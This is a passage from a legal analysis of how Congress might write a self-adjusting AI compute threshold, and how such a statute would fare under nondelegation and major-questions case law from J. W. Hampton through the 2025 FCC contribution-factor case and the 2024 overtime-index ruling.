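Any evidence that does exist is stronger for an upper limit on the minimum than for a lower one. If a laboratory matches M with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the minimum can be no higher than that. If another laboratory tries with 10^25 FLOP and fails, that is much weaker evidence that the minimum is higher, because a third laboratory may know a better method. The agency could run its own test, but a single run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy at least 16,000 A100 chips for four weeks, and more in practice, since chips seldom run at their theoretical top speed.

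Shared costs would be a problem here too. Developers run experiments before a main training run, abandon some attempts, and use older models to generate data for newer ones. If that work contributes to several models, someone must decide how much of its compute to count towards matching M.

A drafter could bring the rule closer to the tariff by setting the threshold at the lowest compute with which any developer had actually matched M. *J. W. Hampton* would support this version well, because it relies on a fact about existing producers. But the rule would always miss the first efficient model. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer matches M with 2 × 10^25, its model is exempt when trained, and the threshold falls only afterwards. The developer would also have a reason to keep the result secret, so the agency would need power to demand records from companies below the threshold.

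If Congress wants the true hypothetical minimum, Taft's reasoning helps only if the law makes clear what the agency is measuring. Taft accepted uncertainty about the size of the cost difference because he thought it was clear what the President was looking for. A statute that only told an agency to find the compute needed to "match" M would leave both the amount and the meaning of "match" uncertain. The agency would have to choose the tests, the margin of error and how long a model may work on each question, and those choices could change the threshold more than any measurement. A court might well uphold the statute anyway under the present test. But it would be harder to argue that the agency was merely finding a fact, the argument that would protect the law if the test became stricter.

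### Forecasts that cut spending

Congress specified a hypothetical in much more detail in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The Act set a maximum federal deficit for each fiscal year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in 1991, and combined this fixed schedule with a yearly official estimate of the deficit.

Each year the directors of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would forecast the coming deficit. If the forecast exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, they would calculate the cuts needed to close the gap, half from defence and half from other programmes, with some programmes exempt. They would send their figures to the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). He would review them and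 issue his own report.

The President then had to order the cuts in the Comptroller General's report and could not change any of the numbers. Congress had a short period to reduce spending by other means before the cuts took effect. The first order, issued on 1 February 1986, would cancel cost-of-living increases for retired federal employees, among other things.

Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing, and a union of federal employees brought a similar case. In *Synar v. United States* (1986), a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected their nondelegation claim. The panel included Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court later that year.

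The challengers argued that spending decisions are so central to Congress's role that it may never delegate them. The judges answered that *J. W. Hampton* had allowed Congress to delegate the closely related power to tax. The challengers also complained that officials could override spending laws. The judges replied that Congress had made those laws conditional on the deficit forecast, much as the tariff in *Field* had depended on a presidential finding. They also saw no problem with the arrangement lasting six years, since the tariff powers had no end date.

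The remaining objection was that the task was too vague. The judges agreed that forecasting a deficit takes considerable judgement and that honest experts could reach different answers. But the officials had discretion only in "the ascertainment of facts and the prediction of facts". They did not have to decide what price was fair or what would serve the public interest, which courts had allowed officials to do under broader laws. The judges thought the forecasts were no harder than the calculations behind the consumer price index or gross national product.

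This is helpful to both a re-estimated index and a reproduction-cost rule, because it extends the tariff reasoning from measured costs to predictions. The deficit that the officials had to forecast was itself partly hypothetical. It was the deficit that would arise if certain things happened, and Congress had listed many of them. A reproduction-cost statute could define its developer in the same way:

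| Subject | Instruction in the 1985 Act | Possible instruction in a compute statute |
|---|---|---|
| General conditions | Assume that current tax and spending laws continue, with some exceptions | Assume the developer knows all published methods, and no secret ones |
| Missing information | Use last year's appropriations if Congress has not passed new ones | Keep last year's threshold if the evidence is insufficient |
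| Special cases | Assume that expiring provisions expire, except certain excise taxes and farm supports | Exclude models trained on M's outputs |
| Technical terms | Define real growth by Commerce Department usage | Define a match by named tests, a margin and a compute limit for each question |

The choice in the first row of the last column is a policy decision. If the law assumes the developer knows only published methods, the threshold will be too high whenever the leading companies have better ones. If it assumes the developer knows every method in use anywhere, the agency must obtain trade secrets and then publish a number that partly reveals them. *Synar* suggests that Congress can choose either, and that the agency would then be making an estimate rather than policy. Whether a real developer could predict that estimate is a separate question, about fair notice.

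The comparison is weaker on agency experience. Officials had forecast budgets for years under a 1974 law, and the judges relied partly on that experience to give meaning to terms that might confuse an outsider. No agency has a comparable record of estimating algorithmic progress, so a compute statute would have to spell out more than the budget law did.

The 1985 Act also barred courts from reviewing the economic data, assumptions and methods behind the Comptroller General's estimates of revenue and spending. The judges accepted this but noted that a court could still check whether he had made the assumptions the Act required. Congress could give a compute estimate similar protection. A court could then review whether the agency had excluded models trained on M's outputs, but not whether it had picked the best statistical method. Without such a clause, the estimate would be subject to arbitrary-and-capricious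 review.

*Synar* carries less authority than *J. W. Hampton*. The judges acknowledged that their views on delegation were not necessary to the outcome, because they struck down the mechanism on another ground. The Supreme Court then left the delegation question undecided.

### Who may do the calculation

The other ground was the Comptroller General's position. The President appoints him, but Congress can remove him by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed 7–2 with the lower court that he could not make the final calculation. Chief Justice Burger wrote for five of the seven that once Congress has passed a law, it may not control how officials carry it out, and that the power to remove an official is a form of control. That power was enough, even though Congress had not tried to remove him.

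The Act's defenders said that the work was mechanical and so was not carrying out the law. Burger disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the Act to decide what calculations it required, and his figures bound the President. The same calculation could therefore be factual enough for Congress to delegate, as the lower court thought, and still involve enough judgement that only the executive branch could do it.

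The argument would apply at least as strongly to A(t), the measured efficiency gain in a re-estimated index, because someone has to choose which models to compare and decide which results to trust. If the figure automatically changes developers' duties, neither GAO nor CBO could have the final say over it. Justice Stevens, who reached the same result as Burger by different reasoning, named the director of CBO among the agents of Congress who cannot make national policy on its behalf.

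An office in the Commerce Department could make the official estimate. The ruling on the 1985 deficit law did not affect independent agencies whose members the President may remove only for stated causes, but an official whom the President can remove at will would be the safest choice. The agency could presumably still ask GAO or CBO for an estimate, as long as it could reject the answer. Private research groups can supply figures on similar terms, as the 2025 case about the FCC's telephone subsidies shows.

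Congress chose the Comptroller General because the House feared that OMB would favour the President and wanted someone else to check its figures. A legislature might have the same worry about an AI index. An administration could report slow progress to reduce the number of regulated developers, or fast progress to increase it. *Bowsher* rules out giving the calculation to Congress's own staff, but Congress could require the agency to publish its data and explain any departure from a CBO or GAO estimate. The 1985 Act similarly required the Comptroller General to explain fully where he differed from the two budget directors.

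The 1985 Act also included a fallback in case a court struck down the reporting procedure. The two directors' figures would go to a joint committee, which had five days to turn them into a resolution. Both houses would vote on it without amendments, and the cuts would follow only if it passed and the President signed it. The Supreme Court let this fallback take effect, so it did not have to guess what Congress would have wanted. It delayed its judgment by up to 60 days to give Congress time to use the fallback.

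The fallback is constitutionally very safe because Congress makes the decision itself, but it gives up the automatic effect. Soon after the ruling, GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) noted that Congress was considering several replacements for the old mechanism. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts and gave the final calculation to OMB. A compute statute could include a different fallback, such as halving the threshold every year if a court strikes down the index. The threshold would then keep falling without relying on anyone's estimate.

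### Changing the number without amending the law

Even the right official may not rewrite a statute. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the President sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel particular spending items and tax benefits in it. The Supreme Court struck the Act down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). Justice Stevens wrote the opinion, which five other justices joined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional*. He reasoned that cancelling an item repealed part of a law. Under the Constitution, a repeal must pass both houses and go to the President, like any other law.

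The government had cited *Field*, in which the President also stopped part of a statute from applying, but the Court saw three critical differences. The tariff suspension depended on a condition that did not yet exist when Congress passed the law, whereas a President who cancelled an item within days was acting on the same facts as Congress. The tariff law also required the President to act once he made his finding. Finally, the President carried out Congress's policy when he suspended the tariff provision, whereas cancelling an item rejected that policy.

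A well-drafted reproduction-cost rule would be on the permitted side of each distinction. The threshold would fall because methods had improved since the law passed, the agency would have to lower it whenever the evidence met the test, and lowering it would serve Congress's stated purpose. A power to lower the threshold "if appropriate" would be weaker because the agency could make the finding and still do nothing. A power to cancel the threshold soon after enactment because an administration disliked it would closely resemble the line-item veto.

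The statute's wording also matters. It could define the threshold as 10^26 FLOP or, if lower, the figure that the agency finds under a stated formula, so that every later threshold would come from the enacted text. If the statute instead set 10^26 FLOP and authorised the agency to "amend" that number, a challenger would have a better argument that the agency was legislating. That argument could still fail, since the 1922 law expressly let the President change rates that Congress had written. In his *Clinton* dissent, Justice Scalia also warned against relying on form, because he saw no real difference between letting the President cancel a spending item and letting him decide whether to spend the money in the first place.

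Both tariff precedents concerned foreign trade, where the Court has often allowed the President more freedom, as the *Clinton* majority pointed out. They are therefore somewhat weaker support for a domestic AI law. But Taft based much of his reasoning on domestic railway rates, and the Court still applies his test to domestic programmes.

The tariff cases also do not help an official to whom Congress has given no power over the number. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise the President to impose tariffs at all. The decision invalidated two sets of duties, including one on imports from Canada, Mexico and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Likewise, an agency authorised only to collect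 reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP could calculate and publish M's reproduction cost, but could not make that figure the new threshold.

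## The FCC's quarterly contribution factor: an agency-computed number upheld in 2025

Every three months the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the percentage of revenue that telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. Congress did not set the percentage, cap it or write the formula. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement six to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case is the leading authority for a re-estimated index, because the FCC recalculates the percentage from new data and the result binds companies without any new law.

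### How the FCC calculates the factor

Since 1996, federal law has required every company that provides interstate telecommunications to help pay for "universal service", which means affordable basic communications for everyone. The FCC spends the money on discounts for poor households, networks in rural and other expensive areas, connections for schools and libraries, and rural health care. The statute says that the contributions must be "sufficient" for these purposes and leaves the FCC to set up the mechanism. The agency chose this formula:

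contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

Both figures are for the coming quarter. If the fund's expenses are projected at $2 billion and the carriers' revenue at $8 billion, the factor is 25%, and a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue must pay $25 million. It can pass the cost on to its customers.

A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the expenses at least 60 days before the quarter starts. At least 30 days before the start, it adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts and reports the total. The FCC reviews these figures, changes them if necessary, calculates the factor and publishes it. The agency then has 14 days to revise the factor. If it does nothing, the factor is "deemed approved" under its rules and takes effect.

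In December 2021 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, joined a carrier and several consumers in using the 14 days to ask for 0% instead. The FCC did not respond, and they sued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on the unusual ground that Congress's delegation of power to the FCC and the FCC's delegation to the private company were unconstitutional in combination. It did not decide whether either delegation was unconstitutional alone.

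Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected all three arguments. She reasoned that one doctrine stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private bodies from governing, so combining two lawful delegations does not make them unlawful. An agency that used private estimates in a compute index would therefore have to pass both tests, but not a third, stricter test for the combination.

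### A limit without a number

The challengers called the contributions taxes and argued that Congress must set a rate or a maximum for any tax. Kagan answered that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, in the 1928 tariff case and in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). She also thought a maximum could be worthless. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have satisfied the challengers while leaving the agency almost completely free.

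She found a better limit in the word "sufficient", which she read as both a floor and a ceiling. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 boxes of pizza, they have not followed your instructions. The FCC may slightly misjudge the amount needed for a quarter, and its rules carry any surplus or shortfall into the next one. But it may not deliberately raise twice what the programmes need.

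Congress could limit a compute index in the same way. The statute might require a threshold low enough to cover every model as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2027, but no lower than that requires. If the agency found that methods had become twice as efficient, it would have to halve the threshold. It could not divide the threshold by four as a precaution, or leave it unchanged because developers had complained.

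Kagan also asked what the money had to be sufficient for, because "sufficient" would have meant little if the FCC could define universal service however it liked. She found the answer in the statute's criteria, which let the FCC subsidise a service only if most residential customers already subscribe to it and it is affordable and essential to education, health or safety. A compute statute needs similar criteria, because "as capable" could mean as capable at chemistry or at long software projects, and efficiency may have improved at different rates in the two. If Congress names the capabilities it cares about, the agency has much less discretion.

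The comparison with the fund is less helpful when the agency makes a mistake. If the FCC overestimates expenses by 10%, every carrier's bill is 10% too high, and the agency can correct this next quarter. If a compute agency overestimates the efficiency gain by 10%, the threshold is 9% too low. Most developers are unaffected, but one whose model falls between the mistaken threshold and the correct one must meet every duty instead of none, and the agency cannot undo the work of complying. The FCC also learns at the end of the quarter what the fund spent, whereas no later event will reveal the true efficiency gain. These differences do not make the delegation unconstitutional, but they give a developer near the threshold a strong reason to sue.

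### A standard that may evolve

The 1996 law describes universal service as an "evolving level" of services, which the FCC must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own programme. Kagan saw the instruction to evolve as guidance, and as nearly unavoidable, because the programme would have become obsolete long ago if Congress had promised a landline in every home. The FCC could fund different services over time because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same.

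This is the most useful part of the ruling for compute thresholds, because it means Congress can order an agency to keep a threshold current, provided that Congress specifies what the threshold must track. If every new model passes one of the agency's tests, the agency could substitute a harder test of the same skill, but it could not narrow the threshold to the ten largest developers, since that would change the purpose. An instruction only to keep the number "up to date" would be much weaker, because it sets no purpose.

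Kagan upheld the law partly by reading it strictly. Under the law, the FCC "shall consider" the criteria, and for years the FCC had taken this to mean that a service need not meet all of them. Kagan held that a service must meet them all. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, describes this as a way to enforce the nondelegation doctrine indirectly, by narrowing a statute instead of striking it down. A court could likewise uphold the statute behind an agency that sets compute thresholds but reduce the agency's power. If the statute told the agency to consider capability, the risk of serious harm and the burden on small developers, the court might hold that the agency can lower the threshold only when all three considerations support doing so.

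Writing for the Court, Kagan also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC pay for "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. The FCC has funded these services without applying the usual criteria, but the challengers had made no specific argument about the provisions. The ruling therefore would not support a similar extra power in a compute statute, such as a power to add "other models of concern" below the threshold.

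### Using a private group's estimates

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the government's power to let private bodies make rules that bind others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry, objecting that private people with interests of their own would be regulating their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

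The Supreme Court thought the telephone fund resembled the second coal law. The FCC appoints the private company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear, and anyone who disagrees with one of its decisions can have the FCC review it afresh. The challengers objected that the FCC approved the company's projections without scrutiny. Kagan replied that it does not matter how often an agency rejects private advice, as long as the advice has no effect until the agency accepts it.

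If Congress wanted to use a private research group's efficiency estimates, the riskiest statute would define A(t), the measured efficiency gain, as whatever figure the group last published. The group would then decide which developers owe legal duties, and no official could overrule it, though unlike the coal producers it would not be regulating its competitors. Congress does sometimes adopt a private body's future standards, as it has with the Pharmacopoeia. But *Consumers' Research* would do little to defend this statute, because Kagan's reasoning depended on the FCC having the final say.

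It would be much safer for the group to recommend a figure and for the agency to adopt, change or reject it. The agency could adopt the group's figure every year without creating a private-delegation problem. The agency should probably also decide by rule which models and tests the group must compare, because those choices are closer to policy than anything the telephone company does and because an independent research group is unlikely to let an agency appoint its board.

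A statute on AI compute thresholds should require the agency to adopt the figure itself, rather than let a private group's figure take effect unless the agency objects within 14 days. In the FCC case, the challengers argued that the words "deemed approved" let private projections become law by default. Kagan answered that the FCC had already reviewed the projections, set the factor and published it, so the 14 days only gave it a last chance to change its mind. That reasoning would not apply if the agency had made no decision before the 14 days began.

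Justice Jackson, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote separately that she doubts the private nondelegation doctrine exists, since nothing in the Constitution's text appears to forbid every delegation to private bodies. Other objections to private estimates remain open. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his dissent that most of the private company's directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the fund. Some outside briefs suggested that this may violate due process, but the challengers had not made that argument. A research group that takes money from AI developers, or campaigns to regulate them, could face the same objection.

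### Challenging a number that has expired

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the challengers had paid their contributions for early 2022 and might have had no way to recover them. Courts normally dismiss a case once a ruling can no longer help anyone. The Supreme Court heard this one anyway because each factor lasts only three months, too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the challengers could expect to face new factors. Several appeals courts had allowed this exception only for challengers who first asked for an emergency order, but the justices found no such requirement in the Supreme Court's past decisions.

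An agency therefore could not avoid review by revising a compute threshold often. The telephone case took three and a half years, so even a threshold revised yearly would have expired several times before a final ruling. A developer that had complied with an old threshold could still challenge it if it was likely to train another model near the current threshold. A victory would mainly protect later models, since no court can undo an evaluation the developer has already done.

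### The case against the ruling

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, saw the contribution factor as a tax rate. He could find no case in which the Court had let an agency tax people within the United States unless Congress had set the rate. He argued that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates the power to tax, because that power is among the government's greatest.

Gorsuch's best evidence was the factor's growth from below 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% by 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. Spending had risen from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion, almost double after inflation. The programme had begun with a debate over whether to subsidise touch-tone telephones and had moved on to broadband and Wi-Fi on school buses. He asked why, if "sufficient" was a ceiling, it had not limited this growth.

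Kagan preferred to start from 1999, because some of the programmes were just beginning in 1998. By her figures, contributions rose from $7.4 billion in 1999, in today's money, to $8.4 billion in 2024. Much of the increase in the factor would then have come from a smaller denominator, because carriers were earning less from services such as long-distance calls. Gorsuch accepted that this explained part of the increase, but thought a real limit should have prevented the growth since 1998.

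A compute index could move further, even if the agency's goals stayed the same. If measured efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.5 × 10^22 in eight years. No member of Congress would have voted for that number. Gorsuch thought even an absurdly high limit on the telephone fund would be worth having, because voters would know whom to blame. A floor in a compute statute would serve the same purpose, because legislators would have to defend the lowest threshold they allowed.

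Gorsuch's objection to the criteria is harder to answer. The FCC had to weigh whether a service was essential, popular, affordable and in the public interest, and Gorsuch saw no common scale for comparing them. He thought Kagan had solved the problem only by rewriting "consider" as "satisfy". A compute statute would have the same flaw if it told an agency to balance safety, innovation, national competitiveness and the burden on small firms, but not if it relied on an index that only measures efficiency.

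A carefully written index would come close to the kind of delegation that Gorsuch accepts. He distinguished the 1922 tariff law because Congress had set the original rate, limited each change to 50% and required the President to find specific facts first. A compute statute with a starting value, a floor and a defined measurement would have all of those features. It would also raise no revenue, so his argument about taxes would not apply directly. But he thinks Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it lets an agency regulate an entire industry, and a licensing regime for AI might count as that kind of regulation.

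### Could the dissent become the law?

Gorsuch did not apply his own stricter test in *Consumers' Research*, because the challengers had told the Court that it need not reconsider the existing test. He noted that his test would leave the executive its traditional powers, such as those over foreign affairs, and hoped the Court would return to it "someday, soon".

Gorsuch would need two more votes for a majority, and he seems further from one than he was in 2019. According to the *FCC v. Consumers' Research* comment, four justices showed interest in a stricter doctrine in *Gundy*, and commentators expected a revival. Chief Justice Roberts, one of the four, joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* but Kagan's opinion in 2025. Justice Kavanaugh, who had once seemed receptive, wrote a concurrence defending the old test.

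He has come no closer since then, because in June 2026 the Court declined to hear the refrigerant case and so did not take up a request to reconsider the test. A drafter should still plan for a stricter test, because a compute statute might be in force for decades and the protection is easy to add. Most of it is a starting value, a floor and a clear definition of what the agency must measure.

### Kavanaugh on independent agencies and national security

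Kavanaugh defended the old test for delegations to the President and to officials whom the President controls. He thought delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will, raised a serious separate problem, because voters have nobody to hold responsible for a bad decision. This objection did not apply to the FCC, because no statutory text protects its commissioners from removal.

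He suggested that the Court could overrule or narrow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that allowed such agencies. Or it could apply a stricter nondelegation test to them, perhaps by requiring them to submit their rules to Congress for approval first. An approval requirement would defeat the purpose of an index, because Congress would have to vote on each new threshold. No other justice joined his opinion, but it gives Congress another reason to assign the index to an executive department such as Commerce.

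He also wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President has some powers of his own and Congress usually intends to give him flexibility. That reasoning might help defend a threshold aimed at foreign military use of AI. It would less clearly help defend a law requiring an American company to test a model before selling it to American customers, even if the law's title included the words "national security".

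### The major questions doctrine after the tariff ruling

Kavanaugh was comfortable with the old test partly because other doctrines now restrain agencies. One is the major questions doctrine, which concerns what a statute authorises rather than whether Congress was allowed to authorise it. It is probably a greater danger to a falling threshold than nondelegation is.

The Supreme Court formally adopted the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Court held that this did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal. The Court likewise held that a workplace safety law did not let an agency order vaccinations for 84 million people, and that the Education Department could not cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programmes.

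In *Learning Resources*, the February 2026 tariff case, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, for different reasons, that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include tariffs. Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine. He noted that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days. No President had used this law for tariffs in its half century, and the sums were far greater than in any earlier case. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the major questions part of his opinion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of the statute.

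Together with the telephone case, the ruling shows where each justice stands:

| Justices | Telephone fund (2025) | Tariffs (2026) | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Lawful | Unlawful | Not needed, since ordinary interpretation was enough |
| Roberts | Lawful | Unlawful | Applied it |
| Barrett | Lawful | Unlawful | Applied it, but as a form of ordinary interpretation |
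| Gorsuch | Unlawful | Unlawful | Applied it, as a safeguard for Congress's power |
| Kavanaugh | Lawful | Lawful | Accepts it for domestic matters, not foreign affairs |
| Thomas, Alito | Unlawful | Lawful | Joined Kavanaugh's dissent |

The tariff case also divided the three justices who had voted against the telephone fund. Thomas wrote his own dissent. By Gorsuch's account, he argued that Congress may hand most of its powers, including the power over tariffs, to the President without limit. A challenger to a compute index could not assume that the three would vote together.

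Two commentators think the ruling leaves the major questions doctrine fairly narrow. Law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine, and that Barrett's support for it is now "nominal at best". Max Sarinsky's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment) concludes that at least five justices, and probably six, would apply the doctrine only if a claimed power is unprecedented, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. Gorsuch has previously argued that political significance or billions of dollars in private costs could be enough.

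Sarinsky's count includes Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who seem to reject the doctrine altogether, so it does not show that a majority has agreed on a three-part test. Still, it suggests that a challenger could not win just by showing that AI is important. But the tariffs failed under both approaches, and an agency that read a vague statute too broadly could also lose under both.

### When a falling threshold would need clearer words

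If Congress enacts the index itself, the doctrine gives a challenger little help, because the agency is using a power that the statute plainly describes, even if the threshold eventually covers thousands of developers. Gorsuch conceded in the telephone case that no rule of interpretation can stop Congress from giving its power away "clearly and unmistakably". The challenger would have to argue that the delegation is unconstitutional, which is harder to win.

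The danger is greater if a statute sets 10^26 FLOP and adds only that the agency may "adjust" the figure as technology changes. That wording allows the agency to lower the threshold, so the dispute would be over how far it may go. Under the forecast for the end of 2028, a tenfold cut would roughly double the number of models covered. The permit thresholds in *Utility Air* would have increased the number of sources needing an operating permit more than 400-fold, and Roberts cited that case for the idea of a "transformative expansion" of power.

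A doubling is therefore unlikely to count as transformative, particularly if the newly covered developers are companies much like those already covered. The agency's position would weaken once the threshold reached university groups and small firms, because the agency would then be regulating a different kind of organisation from the one Congress seemed to have in mind. The duties imposed also matter, as they do under the nondelegation doctrine, and a licensing requirement would need clearer statutory language than a reporting requirement.

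The statute's age could also matter. One point against the tariffs was that no President had used the emergency law that way in fifty years. An agency that lowered the threshold in the statute's first year would have no such history to explain. But if it had made small adjustments for a decade and then cut the threshold a hundredfold, a challenger could call the cut unprecedented.

An agency with no express power over the threshold would be in the weakest legal position. A court that refused to read a vaccine mandate into a workplace-safety law would be unlikely to read a self-adjusting licensing threshold into a general duty to protect the public from dangerous AI.

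Congress can prevent most of these disputes with one sentence directing the agency to lower the threshold whenever its measurements require, "even if this increases the number or kinds of developers covered", but never below a stated floor. The quoted words would show that Congress had foreseen the expansion, and the floor would be the sort of explicit limit that Roberts found in the tariff statutes. If the agency switched to a new way of measuring efficiency and the threshold fell fiftyfold in a single year, a challenger could still argue that Congress had authorised only the old measurement.

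## The overtime salary threshold: an agency's automatic index struck down

The Department of Labor raised the salary below which office workers must get overtime pay, and arranged for the figure to rise every three years without another rule. In *Texas v. Department of Labor*, the state of Texas and a group of employers argued that Congress had not given the department the power to do this, whereas the challengers in the telephone case had argued that Congress gave away too much power. On 15 November 2024, Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas struck down both the increases and the automatic updates in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). The ruling suggests that courts could also strike down a compute threshold that an agency indexed on its own initiative.

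### A figure that kept going out of date

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay time and a half for work beyond 40 hours a week. It exempts anyone who works in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". The Secretary of Labor may define and delimit those terms "from time to time by regulations", subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on rulemaking. The exemption does not mention pay, but the Department of Labor has required a minimum salary for it since 1938, to quickly screen out workers whose duties obviously do not qualify. Workers below the minimum get overtime whatever their jobs involve, while those above it are exempt only if their duties also qualify.

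The salary minimum goes out of date as pay rises, much as a compute threshold does as methods improve. In 1975 the Department set "interim" figures that lasted 29 years. By 1991 a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage earned $170 a week, more than the $155 the Department required for executives.

The Department first tried an index in 2016, in a rule that doubled the minimum from $455 to $913 a week and updated it every three years. Judge Amos Mazzant, of the same Texas court, blocked the rule that year and struck it down in 2017, in *Nevada v. Department of Labor*. He held that such a high minimum made salary the deciding factor, when Congress had chosen duties. The updates fell together with the minimum itself, so *Nevada* is weaker authority on indexing than *Texas*. The Department adopted a lower minimum in 2019, without an index, and tried again in April 2024:

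| From | Minimum weekly salary | Method |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | $684 | 20th percentile of full-time salaried pay in the lowest-paid region and in retail |
| July 2024 | $844 | The same percentile, with newer data |
| January 2025 | $1,128 | 35th percentile |
| July 2027, then every three years | Not yet known | Automatic update from current earnings data |

The Department estimated that the first increase would end the exemption for about one million workers and the second for three million more, and that the rule would affect six million by the tenth year. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *US Department of Labor Promulgates Final Minimum Wage and Overtime Exemption Rule*, the Department kept the power to delay an update by 120 days if it had proposed a new rule at least 150 days beforehand.

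### The objections to "autopilot"

Jordan decided the case entirely on the Department's authority under the statute, so he did not reach Texas's claims under the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. He rejected the index for several separate reasons.

He began with the words "from time to time by regulations". In his view, they require the Department to act repeatedly, looking at current facts and making a decision each time. The gaps between past rules had ranged from two to 29 years, but the Department had made each change through a new rule. An index would instead make one decision apply forever, and he found nothing in the exemption that let the Department put its rulemaking "on autopilot".

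That reading is open to doubt. The index was part of a regulation, and Congress may have meant only that the Department could write a definition and revisit it later. In a parallel case in another Texas court, the Department similarly argued that automatic updates would not stop it from making new rules from time to time. The challenger, a software company called Flint Avenue, LLC, called this argument backwards in its *Plaintiff's Response to Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). It said the power to change the exemption by rule did not include a power to change it without one.

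Jordan also relied on the fact that Congress had not ordered indexing for the overtime salary, though it has ordered indexing in other laws, including those on pension funding and on oil and gas leases. Congress has never indexed the federal minimum wage, and a 2012 bill to index the overtime salary did not pass. In 2004 the Department itself had rejected an index as contrary to what Congress intended. It now argued that Congress had not prohibited one. Jordan replied that this was not enough, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

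Two months earlier, in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Jordan, had rejected a similar argument about congressional silence. An employer pointed out that Congress had written a minimum salary into the exemption for baseball players but not into this one. The court said the omission did not stop the Department from adding a minimum under its power to define terms. Jordan distinguished the case in a footnote. He wrote that the word "executive" suggests a certain level of pay and that the Department had used salary tests for decades, whereas indexing had no connection to any word in the exemption and no such history. A new AI regulator would not have to explain an old statement against indexing, but it also could not rely on long practice.

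His third objection was that the index tracked the pay of all salaried workers in one part of the country, regardless of their duties. Many workers would therefore lose their exemption in July 2027 even though neither their jobs nor their pay had changed.

If nobody updates the minimum, the reverse happens, and workers whose pay rises with inflation lose overtime although their duties are the same. Still, Jordan identified a real weakness in this formula, because a percentile always puts the same share of salaried workers below the line, even if the share who do executive work has doubled. A compute rule that covered the top 10% of models by training compute would have the same weakness. An index of algorithmic progress would be easier to defend if the statute concerned capability, because it would measure how much compute a given capability now takes.

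Finally, Jordan held that the updates would unlawfully skip notice and comment. The Department had explained that its rules had often come many years apart, and that an index would keep the figure current without the difficulty of repeated rulemaking. He found this "puzzling", because he thought that if the Department had made rules too rarely, it should make them more often. He also objected that the index would protect the Department from judicial review. That objection seems overstated, since the index was challenged in court three years before its first update was due.

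### Arithmetic or a new rule?

The public had a chance to comment on the formula before the Department adopted it. In *Flint Avenue*, the Department argued that later updates would "simply apply updated data" to a method already in the regulations, and so would not be new regulations. The company answered that courts look at what an agency's action does, not what the agency calls it. It cited *Azar v. Allina Health Services*, a 2019 Supreme Court case, and said that any change in who is exempt alters people's rights and so requires public comment.

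Jordan did not examine the Department's argument in detail. The company's answer goes too far, because many formulas change what people owe without a new rule each time. The FCC's contribution factor, for example, changes every quarter. A better test is how much the agency still has to decide. If an outsider could work out the new figure from the regulation and public data, another round of comments would add little. The overtime updates nearly met that standard, since they would have used a percentile from official earnings data.

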